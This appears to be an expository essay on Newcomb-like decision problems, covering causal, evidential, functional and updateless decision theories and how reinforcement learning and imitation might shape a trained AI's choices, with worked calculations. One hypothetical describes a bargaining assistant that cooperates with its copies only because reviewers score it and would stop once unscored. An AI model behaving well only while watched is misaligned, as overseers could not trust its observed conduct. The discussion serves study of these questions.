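# Newcomb-like problems and the decision theory a trained AI would end up with

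## Newcomb's problem and what it means for an AI to have a decision theory

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. Its main theories imply the same choice in nearly every everyday situation, but they conflict in Newcomb-like problems, where the outcome depends on a prediction of what the agent will choose, or on another agent whose choice is correlated with its own. The physicist William Newcomb devised the first of these problems, the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers have debated it ever since.

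People seldom face a very good predictor of their choices and never face an exact copy of themselves, but software can face both. A developer can run an AI system through a rehearsal of a situation before the real thing, or start a thousand copies of it and have them deal with one another. The decision theory such a system follows therefore makes a practical difference. Developers don't normally write that theory in by hand, because the system's behaviour comes from training. Asking what sort of theory training would produce is slightly odd, partly because "the AI's decision theory" can mean several different things.

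### The two boxes

An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. (In the original version, it also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to toss a coin.) The agent knows these rules but doesn't know the forecast.

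| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent chooses after the predictor has acted, so nothing the agent does can change what is in the box. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Causal Decision Theory*, the essential feature of the problem is a correlation between an inferior act and a good state of affairs that the act does not cause. The order of events matters only because it guarantees that the choice has no influence on the prediction, and any other way of guaranteeing this would work as well.

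### Two ways to take an average

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both tell the agent to maximise expected utility, which is an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. They differ over which probabilities to use. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, set out both formulas for AI agents. Simplified a little to fit the boxes, they are:

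EDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is an action the agent can take, and *s* is a state of the world that the agent can't see and that its action doesn't cause, such as the contents of the opaque box. u(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* when the state is *s*. P(s) is the probability the agent gives *s* before taking its own choice into account, and P(s | a) is the probability it gives *s* supposing it has done *a*. Σ means the sum over all states. An evidential agent takes the action with the highest V, and a causal agent the one with the highest U.

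In the fuller version, Everitt and colleagues write the causal probability of an outcome *e* as P(e | do(a)). The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. It means setting the action directly, regardless of what would normally cause it. This deletes every arrow that leads into the action, including the one from the agent's character, which the predictor also studied. The action then carries no information about the agent's character, so it doesn't change the probability that the box is full.

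Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100, whichever choice the agent makes, and let a dollar count as one unit of utility. For EDT the sums are:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An evidential agent therefore takes one box, and it isn't close. For CDT, write *q* for the agent's probability that the box is full:

One-boxing: q × $1,000,000

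Two-boxing: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *q*. The comparison doesn't depend on the predictor's 99% accuracy, so a more accurate predictor wouldn't change the causal agent's choice.

How good does the predictor have to be before the two theories part ways? Put *p* in place of 0.99. One-boxing has the higher V when

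p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000

which simplifies to 2,000,000 × p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. A predictor that does a hair better than a coin toss is enough. David Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gave the general rule: the accuracy must exceed (1 + r)/2, where *r* is the value of the small sure sum divided by the value of the large one. What has to clear the bar is the average of two accuracies, one for the case where the agent one-boxes and one for the case where it two-boxes, so the predictor can be mediocre at spotting one of the two.

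Everitt and colleagues think Newcomb-like problems are fairly common because the predictor only needs to beat chance if the stakes are lopsided enough. Employers guess how trustworthy the people they hire are, and parents guess what their children are up to. These guesses are far from perfect, but they are better than chance. A predictor of an AI system may be in a much better position, since it may be able to read the system's source code.

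### Why philosophers still disagree

The case for two-boxing is a dominance argument. Taking both boxes is better in every possible state, so the agent doesn't need to know which state is the actual one. Either the million is in the opaque box or it isn't. If it is, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to leave with as much money as possible would always advise taking both, and the agent knows this without asking.

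A dominance argument works, however, only if the states are independent of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he shouldn't study. His argument fails because studying affects whether he passes. Most of the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which kind of independence the argument needs. Causal theorists require only causal independence, which holds because the choice doesn't affect what is in the box. Evidential theorists require probabilistic independence, which doesn't hold because a full box is far more likely given one-boxing, so they reject the dominance argument here for the same reason they reject the student's.

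One-boxers can also object to the values CDT assigns. If an agent thinks it is probably a two-boxer and so puts the chance of a full box at 1%, CDT values one-boxing at $10,000. But an agent who one-boxes with this predictor should expect about $990,000. It seems strange to compare options using a figure the agent wouldn't believe if it took that option. The causal theorist will answer that the figure measures what the act adds to a situation already in place, not what one-boxers can expect to receive, so the evidence the act gives about the box is irrelevant.

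The most familiar argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up with millions and two-boxers with thousands. Lewis's 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?* takes its title from the taunt that two-boxers would be rich if their choice were so clever. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose. In his words, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so even one-boxers who get the million give up $1,000 they could have had.

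Two-boxers would like both sides to accept that reply as neutral, because a good enough predictor could always arrange for irrational people to get rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. Lewis tried to show this and found that he couldn't. Suppose a reliable predictor promises a million to anyone it expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is two-boxing, then two-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, so EDT counts it as rational after all, which contradicts the assumption. The same happens if the irrational choice is one-boxing. EDT can't rank the two choices equally either, because then the predictor would leave nothing and the extra $1,000 would make two-boxing better. The case is therefore impossible, and Lewis called the result a standoff. An evidential agent who knows the rules can never expect to lose a fortune by being rational in its own sense,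 and it may consistently go on treating the money as proof that its choice was rational.

Causal theorists have looked for a better link between rationality and wealth. J. Dmitri Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* is a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe. Chloe ends up with a new causal theory on which the sign of rationality is the wealth an agent creates over the long run, not the wealth it merely has. A one-boxer can object that "creates" is a causal word, so the test already favors Chloe's view.

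Some people think a perfect predictor would settle the argument in favor of one-boxing, because the only possible outcomes would then be $1,000,000 and $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal theorists reply that certainty changes nothing, since an agent who one-boxes is sure of the $1,000,000 but would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can agree, however, that a rational person who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box early enough to influence the prediction. This concession matters a good deal for machines. On this view, cultivating the disposition is rational, but the one-boxing that follows from it is not. Someone who takes both boxes without having cultivated the disposition still chooses correctly, though they may have prepared badly.

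PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports the latest large survey of professional philosophers, from 2020. Of the 1,071 who answered the Newcomb question, 39% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% towards one box, and 31% gave some other answer. (The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one answer.) Another 714 skipped the question or said they didn't know the issue well enough. Two-boxing had a much larger lead among the 48 decision theorists, who have thought about the problem longest, with 73% favouring two boxes and 21% one. That group is small, though, and its preference may partly reflect who chooses to enter the field.

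### Playing against a copy

The version of the problem that arises most naturally for software has no boxes in it. In a prisoner's dilemma two players, who can't communicate, each choose to cooperate or to defect. Suppose that cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2. The payoffs to "you" are then:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 1 | −1 |
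| You defect | 2 | 0 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you play against an exact or near copy of yourself. As in any prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

An evidential agent playing against a perfect copy expects its twin to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates, for a payoff of 1 rather than 0. A causal agent holds fixed the probability *q* that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* − 1 and defecting is worth 2*q*, so it defects, because defecting is worth 1 more whatever *q* is. Two causal agents therefore get 0 each, while two evidential agents get 1 each.

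Lewis argued that this dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. He redescribed it so that each prisoner may take a thousand dollars, and each receives a million if and only if the other leaves his thousand alone. The other prisoner's choice then serves as the prediction. Prediction needs only a process whose result is good evidence of what the agent will do, and the best such process is to build a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of the situation, and watch. The replica could be a flesh-and-blood duplicate or, Lewis added in 1979, "a pattern of bits in a computer". Later philosophers have questioned whether every prisoner's dilemma matches Newcomb's problem, since a prisoner and a box-chooser may know different things about their situations, but the match seems solid for twins who know that they are twins.

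Lewis's threshold also applies here. Suppose the twin makes the same choice as you with probability *p*. The evidential value of cooperating is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1, and that of defecting is p × 0 + (1 − p) × 2 = 2 − 2p. Cooperating has the higher value when p > 0.75. This matches Lewis's formula, (1 + r)/2, with r = 1/2, because the sure gain from defecting is 1 and the prize that depends on the other player is 2. So an evidential agent would cooperate with a fairly close relative, but not with a stranger that matches its choice only 60% of the time. In Newcomb's problem, the prize is a thousand times the sure gain, so the threshold is much lower.

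In the twin case, no predictor rewards one type of mind, which weakens the reply that the riches were reserved for the irrational. The defector does badly because its twin reasoned the same way and also defected. A causal theorist will still insist that each twin would have done better by defecting alone. That is true, but neither can defect alone if they are exact copies with identical inputs.

Two newer theories also recommend one-boxing and cooperating with an exact copy, but for different reasons. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even after it has made observations. FDT belongs to a wider family of "logical" decision theories.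 According to the Alignment Forum entry *Newcomb's Problem*, these theories treat the output of the agent's algorithm as a logical fact on which both the prediction and the actual choice depend, so the agent prefers an algorithm that outputs "one-box".

### Reward, policy and update

A trained AI system has a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. They determine its policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The system acts by sampling from these probabilities. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is what it writes next.

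The distinction between a policy and an action matters for copies. If two copies of a model each cooperate with probability 0.9 and make independent random draws, they make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). In the remaining 18%, one cooperates and the other defects, even though their policies are identical. A copy that already knew the probability was 0.9 would learn nothing about the other copy's choice from its own draw.

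In reinforcement learning, the system acts and then receives a score for what it did, called the reward. The score may come from a program that checks whether some code runs, from a person who compares answers, or from another model that acts as grader. A training update follows: an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly, so that actions which earned more than usual become more probable and actions which earned less become rarer. One standard form of the update is

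new θ = θ + α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | x)

where θ stands for the parameters, α is a small step size, R is the reward, and b is a baseline, roughly the reward one would have expected. π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *x*. The last factor, ∇ log π(a | x), is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that action more probable.

A toy model with a single parameter, θ, shows the size of one training step. The model checks its arithmetic with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% when θ starts at 0. Suppose it checks once and earns a reward of 1 against a baseline of 0.5. The derivative of the log-probability of checking is one minus the probability, or 0.5. With a step size of 0.4, the new θ is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of checking rises to about 52.5%. Training repeats this kind of update many times over many parameters.

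The update contains neither P(s) nor P(s | a). It doesn't depend on why an action earned its reward, or on whether the model chose the action by weighing causes, weighing evidence or following a rule of thumb. It tends to strengthen whatever in the model made the rewarded action likely, so any decision theory that emerges is a by-product. Training might produce a reward-seeker, meaning a model that acts in order to obtain whatever its grader rewards, but it might equally produce a model with some other aim that happened to score well.

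Reinforcement learning also usually relies on an assumption that Newcomb-like problems break. Everitt and colleagues call it dualism: the agent stands apart from its environment and influences it only through its actions, and the environment has no other information about the agent. That holds for a program that plays chess or go. It fails once the environment contains a copy of the program or somebody who has read its code. An action is then a means and a piece of evidence at the same time. (Their homely example is looking at cat pictures online, which is a means of procrastination and may also be evidence of bad air in the room.)

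Everitt and colleagues found that EDT splits into two versions for agents that act repeatedly. One treats only the next action as evidence about the hidden state, and the other treats the agent's whole future policy as evidence. CDT extends in only one natural way. So saying that an AI follows EDT doesn't fully specify its decision theory if the AI makes more than one choice.

### What "the AI's decision theory" can mean

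Someone who asks which decision theory an AI has may be asking about the pattern of its choices. A researcher can find this pattern by giving the system many Newcomb-like problems, varying the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and seeing which formula fits. This requires no access to the system's inner workings, and for many purposes the pattern is what people care about. But a pattern of choices reveals a theory only if one already knows what the system values. In the twin dilemma, for example, the model might care about its copy's payoff as much as its own. The joint total is 2 if both cooperate, 1 if exactly one does, and 0 if neither does. Cooperating therefore adds 1 to the total whatever the twin does, so a strict causal agent with these values would cooperate every time. An observer who assumed that the model was selfish would mistake it for an evidential agent.

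An AI's decision theory can also mean the reasoning that produces its choices, in particular whether it considers what its action would cause or what its action would indicate. Some of this may be visible in the reasoning a language model writes before it answers, provided that writing reflects what actually drives the answer. The model may also have no general method. It could one-box because it has read many discussions of Newcomb's problem and picked up the habit, and then do something quite different when the same structure turns up in a negotiation over delivery dates.

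The phrase can also refer to the theory that the AI endorses on reflection, or to the one it would build into a successor. These two are usually the same, but the causal theorists' concession about preparation shows how they can differ. An AI that thinks two-boxing is correct may still have good causal reasons to write a successor that one-boxes, if predictors will examine the successor before it chooses.

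An AI's choices can suggest one decision theory while its written reasoning follows another. Suppose a company runs many copies of a bargaining assistant, and the copies often face one another in what amounts to a twin prisoner's dilemma. They cooperate 98 times in 100, which suggests that the assistant follows evidential decision theory, or perhaps FDT. But its written reasoning is causal and treats its score from reviewers as the payoff. It notes that reviewers score these exchanges and mark down anyone who defects, and it concludes that cooperating will bring about a higher score.

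When asked in the abstract whether to cooperate with a copy of oneself, the assistant argues for defecting, because one can't influence the copy's choice. The company then asks it to draft instructions for its successor. Other firms will inspect these instructions before they deal with the successor. The assistant includes a firm commitment to cooperate with copies, because the commitment will cause those firms to offer better terms.

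The more useful description depends on what the company wants to know. The logs are probably the best guide to tomorrow's bargaining under the same reviewers. If the company plans to stop the reviews, it would need to read the AI's reasoning, because that reasoning implies the AI will stop cooperating once it is no longer scored.

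## The smoking lesion, where abstaining brings only good news

In Newcomb's problem and the twin dilemma, causal theorists have to explain why their agents end up with less. The smoking lesion is instead a problem for evidential theorists, because EDT seems to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure merely because abstaining is a good sign. Medical cases like this one allow a more confident verdict than Newcomb's problem does, according to *Egan and Agents*, and philosophers usually take them to favour CDT.

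Suppose smoking is harmless. A brain lesion makes people likely to smoke and, by a separate route, likely to get cancer. Smokers get cancer far more often than non-smokers, but only because more of them have the lesion. Should someone smoke if she enjoys it and doesn't know whether she has the lesion?

According to Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies made a similar claim in the 1950s, when the link between smoking and cancer became widely known. They suggested that a genetic disposition caused both, and assumed that people who believed this would go on smoking. EDT seems to imply that those people should quit anyway.

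Since smoking does cause lung cancer, the example invites confusion, and Everitt and colleagues prefer a version with a parasite. The parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and also gives them unpleasant symptoms. Somebody hands the agent a kitten. Petting it is pleasant and can't cause an infection, but infected people are more likely to do it, so naive EDT advises against petting. (The name can mislead too. Andy Egan used "Smoking Lesion" for a different case, meant as a counterexample to CDT. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, replied to it: Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, argued that Egan's cases add nothing to the existing case against CDT.)

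### The sums

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 people, half have the lesion, and smoking doesn't affect anyone's risk of cancer. Of those with the lesion, 90% smoke and 80% get cancer. Of those without it, 10% smoke and 5% get cancer.

| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Have the lesion | 900 | 100 |
| Don't have the lesion | 100 | 900 |
| Get cancer | 725 | 125 |

The 725 cases among smokers are 80% of 900 plus 5% of 100. Smoking is worth 10 to the agent, and cancer costs her 1,000. If she treats her own choice as the same sort of evidence as anyone else's, EDT gives:

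Smoking: 10 − 0.725 × 1,000 = −715

Abstaining: 0 − 0.125 × 1,000 = −125

CDT keeps her probability of having the lesion at 50% whatever she does, which makes her probability of cancer 42.5%:

Smoking: 10 − 0.425 × 1,000 = −415

Abstaining: 0 − 0.425 × 1,000 = −425

Smoking is better by 10, and it would still be better by 10 if she started with some other probability of having the lesion.

An agent who follows naive EDT therefore gives up 10 without changing her health. Schwarz asks why someone who cares about whether they have cancer, rather than whether they know about it, would make their life worse to suppress the evidence. FDT gives the same answer as CDT here, according to the Alignment Forum entry *smoking lesion*. The lesion doesn't run or predict the agent's decision procedure, so a different output from that procedure wouldn't change who has the lesion.

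### The tickle defence

The best-known reply on behalf of EDT is the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s and Ahmed later endorsed. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or "tickle", that they can notice. Once the agent has noticed her urge, she already has the bad news about the lesion, and lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence that she has it.

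Adding an observed urge to the example shows how this works. Suppose everyone with the lesion feels the urge and nobody else does. As before, 90% of people with the urge smoke and 10% of people without it do, so the table doesn't change. An agent who feels the urge has an 80% chance of cancer whether or not she smokes, so EDT scores smoking at −790 and abstaining at −800. Without the urge, the scores are −40 and −50. EDT recommends smoking in both cases, by the same margin as CDT.

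The urge doesn't have to be a perfect sign of the lesion. Suppose 95% of people with the lesion feel it, and so do 5% of people without it. Someone who feels the urge then has a 76.25% chance of cancer, and smoking doesn't change that, provided the lesion influences smoking only through the urge.

However, the agent needs to read her own urge very accurately. In the version where the urge and the lesion always go together, suppose she thinks she feels the urge but misreads herself one time in a hundred. Abstaining would raise the chance that she is mistaken, since people without the urge seldom smoke. Her probability of having the lesion is 99.9% if she smokes and 91.7% if she abstains. Smoking scores about −789 and abstaining about −738, so EDT again recommends abstaining.

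In this example, EDT recommends smoking only if she reads herself correctly more than 99.85% of the time. The requirement is so strict because cancer is a hundred times as bad as smoking is good, so EDT recommends abstaining if abstaining lowers her probability of cancer by more than one percentage point. Even a little leftover correlation is enough to do that.

The defence also faces a problem if the lesion can cause smoking without causing the urge. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed answers that someone in this situation can't really choose between smoking and not smoking. She can only choose whether to try, and trying is no evidence of the gene, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz agrees in a post on Ahmed's work, *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*.

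### Can the case really arise?

Ahmed rejects most of the supposedly realistic Newcomb-like problems. The ones he accepts are prisoner's dilemmas between similar people, where EDT recommends cooperating, which isn't obviously bad advice. If he is right, critics can't use the medical cases to show that EDT goes wrong in ordinary life.

Schwarz doubts that people know their own desires this well, and many popular psychological theories support his doubt. Rationality doesn't require such knowledge either. An agent can reliably choose whatever maximises expected utility given her actual beliefs and desires, even if she can't say what they are.

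Ahmed suggests that deliberation would supply the missing knowledge. A person who decides to smoke becomes confident that she will smoke, and from this she learns about her desire. Schwarz answers that the information comes too late. While she is undecided, smoking would still be bad news. Once she is certain that she will smoke, EDT can't assign any value to abstaining, because it would have to condition on an act to which she gives zero probability.

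A more interesting reply concerns the agent's reason for abstaining. Suppose she knows that if she abstains, it will be because smoking is bad news. Abstaining then shows only that she reasons like an evidential theorist, which has nothing to do with the lesion, so smoking wasn't bad news after all. The forum post *What's Wrong with Evidential Decision Theory?* similarly argues that abstaining because one can't stand tobacco is good news, but abstaining to avoid cancer is neutral. This challenges the sums above, which assumed that her choice carries the same information as other people's, since presumably few of the 1,000 non-smokers in the table abstained after calculating expected utility.

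Schwarz tries to get around this with a case he calls Smoking Lesion 2. People with the bad gene want to smoke so much that they would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither, so by EDT's own standard they ought to smoke. Everyone else has at most a weak desire to smoke. The agent lacks the gene, but she doesn't know this and can't tell how strong her desire is. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would be excellent evidence that she doesn't have it, and EDT recommends abstaining. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the story is coherent, but he thinks a single coherent case of clearly bad advice would be a problem for EDT, however unrealistic the case.

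Evidential theorists also have to avoid proving too much. If an agent's known motives made her act uninformative about everything it doesn't cause, EDT would agree with CDT everywhere, including in Newcomb's problem. The more sophisticated tickle defences do have this effect, and Ahmed objected in *Causation and Decision* (2010) that they lead to "unacceptable instability" in cases where the right act is obvious. The simple defence is limited to cases where something the agent can notice beforehand accounts for the whole link between the lesion and the choice. An exact twin shares every step of the agent's reasoning, so her final choice is still evidence of what the twin does, even after she has noticed an urge.

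### Learning from one's own choices and from other people's

A learner that tries both acts doesn't need the tickle defence. Suppose a program tosses a coin to choose for each of a long series of simulated people from this population. The lesion doesn't affect the coin, so smokers and non-smokers both get cancer 42.5% of the time. The average reward is −415 for smoking and −425 for abstaining. A program that compares the two averages will choose smoking, even though it has no concept of causation.

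In *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, Schulte and Poupart (2024) give a general argument that a learner exploring for itself faces no confounders, because it has access to the causes of its own actions. A confounder is an unobserved factor that influences both an act and its reward, which makes ordinary conditional probabilities misleading about the act's effects. In their example, an athlete's health affects both whether she shoots and whether she scores. She knows if she is injured and can allow for it, but a coach who learns by watching her may not know. Their argument resembles the tickle defence, since both depend on the agent's access to the causes of its choices. This condition is easier for a program to meet, because its choices may depend only on its inputs and a random number.

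A model fitted to records of other people's choices keeps the correlation between smoking and cancer. It learns from the table that 72.5% of smokers and 12.5% of non-smokers get cancer, which is correct for those people. If its developers then have it pick the act with the better predicted outcome, it abstains, as a naive evidential agent would. More records only make the two percentages more precise. The records would look the same in a world without the lesion, where smoking itself raised the risk from 12.5% to 72.5% and abstaining would be right.

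Yu (2026) proved in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* that this limit can remain even with unlimited records. In a family of two-action environments, any learner restricted to records falls short of the best policy in at least one environment, while a single informative experiment is enough to close the gap. Records can suffice if they include every act in every relevant situation and no hidden factor influences both the act and its outcome, but having a lot of data guarantees neither condition.

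Confounding takes a slightly different form in sequence models, which produce text or actions by repeatedly predicting the next item. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model is trained on the expert's choices and their results, but not on what the expert knew, so every choice in its training data leads to the prize. When the model acts for itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, though the true probability is one half. The error comes a step later than in the smoking lesion, where a naive evidential agent picks an act for the good news it would bring. This model picks by imitation, then wrongly treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is.

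False beliefs of this kind can also make later choices worse. Ortega and colleagues had a model imitate an expert at a slot machine with five arms, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. When the model treated its own past choices as evidence of what an expert knew, it tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown it settled on a wrong arm. When it treated them as interventions and learned only from the payouts, it found the best arm in all three. Three runs are only an illustration, but the mechanism is clear. Their proposed remedy requires an expert during training to show what it would have done at each of the model's steps. They wrote that it was an open problem how to avoid the error using only recorded demonstrations.

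Later work found that the expert isn't always necessary. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five varied. The experts knew the full code, so the model learned to predict success once it had set the last switches, even though it was guessing. Further training on its own attempts, with the failures marked as failures, cut a measure of this false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of padlocks it opened barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

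Douglas and colleagues also described a version in which the hidden factor is the identity of the player. In a three-round card game, playing three diamonds always wins, while starting with a heart wins half the time whatever follows. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners started with a heart, because most who start with a diamond make a mistake later. A model trained on those players and asked to play like a winner will therefore usually start with a heart. It treats its own first move as evidence that the player is a poor one. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeatedly retraining such a model on its own winning games would eventually lead it to the best strategy.

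A learner that can't experiment may still be able to use a signal that reveals the hidden cause, as the urge does. In simulations reported in the survey *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), policies that used a noisy signal of the confounder did better than policies that ignored it. How noisy the signal can be depends on the stakes, as the case of the agent who misread her urge one time in a hundred showed. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) adds that a learner can sometimes use the history of the interaction to infer what the expert could see. Factors that the expert couldn't see either pose a different problem, because they contaminate the demonstrations themselves.

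A language model could treat its own words as interventions only if it could tell them apart from everyone else's. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) found signs of this ability in models that had been through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each of five such models was more certain of the next word when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. A Llama model that had only learned to predict text showed almost no such difference. The study tested only whether models recognise their own words, not whether they discount them as evidence.

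## Parfit's hitchhiker, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging

In Newcomb's problem, the agent chooses without knowing whether the box is full. If she could see into it first, her choice would no longer give her evidence about its contents, so EDT would recommend two-boxing, as CDT does. An agent who follows either theory can then do much worse than one who sticks to a rule she would have chosen beforehand. Cases like this led some researchers to propose theories that evaluate policies instead of single actions.

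### Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent boxes

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert with no cash. A driver offers to take her to town if she will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to him. He can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but he can tell with 99% accuracy whether she will pay, and he leaves without her if he thinks she won't. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. Once she is at the cash machine, should she pay?

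A causal agent keeps her money, because paying can't affect a rescue that has already happened. An evidential agent keeps hers too. In the desert, it would have been excellent news to learn that she was going to pay. Now that she knows she is in town, paying would tell her only that she is $1,000 poorer. Both agents can foresee in the desert that they will reason this way, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. The expected losses are:

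An agent who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

An agent who would refuse: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Either agent would gladly bind herself to pay if the desert offered some way of doing it.

Gary Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees both boxes full. An agent who sees the million will take the $1,000 as well, according to both CDT and EDT. But the predictor expects this, so she will usually see an empty box. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, work out that she can expect $11,000 from a predictor that is right 99% of the time. An agent who reliably leaves the $1,000 beside a full box can expect $990,010.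 (The last $10 comes from the 1% of cases where the predictor errs, the box is empty and she takes the $1,000.)

Some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, think this shows that such intuitions deserve little trust, since the two problems differ only in their framing. People may favor paying because they imagine the desert vividly or feel they owe the driver for saving their life. But if gratitude makes paying seem right, the agent values something besides money, and an agent with those values who follows causal decision theory might pay too. The comparison therefore works best with a driver nobody could feel grateful to.

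Information can also harm an evidential agent. If she can't see into the box, she takes it alone and expects $990,000, but if she can see into it, she takes both boxes and expects only $11,000. She would therefore pay a great deal for a blindfold, which is odd, because she could always ignore what she saw. Yudkowsky and Soares note that economists usually assume a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off.

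### XOR blackmail

In the hitchhiker problem, an agent who is willing to pay does better. Soares and Fallenstein published a problem in 2015 where an agent who is willing to pay does worse, and where EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor with a reputation for honesty finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts what she would do if she received a certain letter. In the letter, the predictor asks for $1,000 and explains that it sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and won't pay. (In logic, "XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) The predictor never errs or lies, and it has no influence on whether she has termites. Suppose 1% of houses like hers have termites.

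| | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent who would pay | The letter comes and she loses $1,000 | No letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| An agent who would refuse | No letter comes and she loses nothing | The letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The payer's expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000, and the refuser's is 0.01 × $1,000,000. Both have a 1% risk of termites. The payer loses $990 more on average because 99 times in 100 she gets a letter and pays.

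An evidential agent accepts this calculation until the letter arrives. She then reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, and that if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays. Someone who pays gets the letter only when she has no termites, so the letter is good news for her, and a predictor who knows she will pay can keep taking her money by sending it.

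A causal agent refuses to pay because paying won't remove any termites, whatever she learns from the letter. If she knows that she would refuse, she can infer from the letter that her house has termites, and she should keep the $1,000 for repairs.

The tickle defence doesn't help EDT here. An evidential agent can understand her motives perfectly and still find that paying is good evidence that her house is sound, because the predictor made the letter depend on the choice itself. Yudkowsky and Soares add that she pays even if she already expects to pay. They consider the smoking lesion too confused to be a fair test of EDT and offer this case as a better one.

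By coincidence, the payer's expected loss is $10,990 in both problems, but the refuser's is $990,000 in the desert and only $10,000 in XOR blackmail. Refusing is so much worse in the desert because the hitchhiker's willingness to pay affects whether she is rescued, while the homeowner's affects only whether she gets a letter.

### Counterfactual mugging

In both problems so far, the better policy also does better in the situation the agent is most likely to face. That isn't true in counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads, and the predictor explains the setup and asks for the $100.

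Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. After heads, paying costs $100 and gains nothing, so CDT and EDT both refuse. The hitchhiker who pays has at least had her life saved. Here the reward belongs to a course of events that didn't happen, and the agent knows that it didn't.

Some people who would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker are unwilling to pay the predictor in counterfactual mugging. Others treat it as a fair bet that they lost, and think a person who makes good bets has to pay when she loses. The comparison isn't perfect, since she never agreed to a bet and may only learn of the game when the predictor asks for the money.

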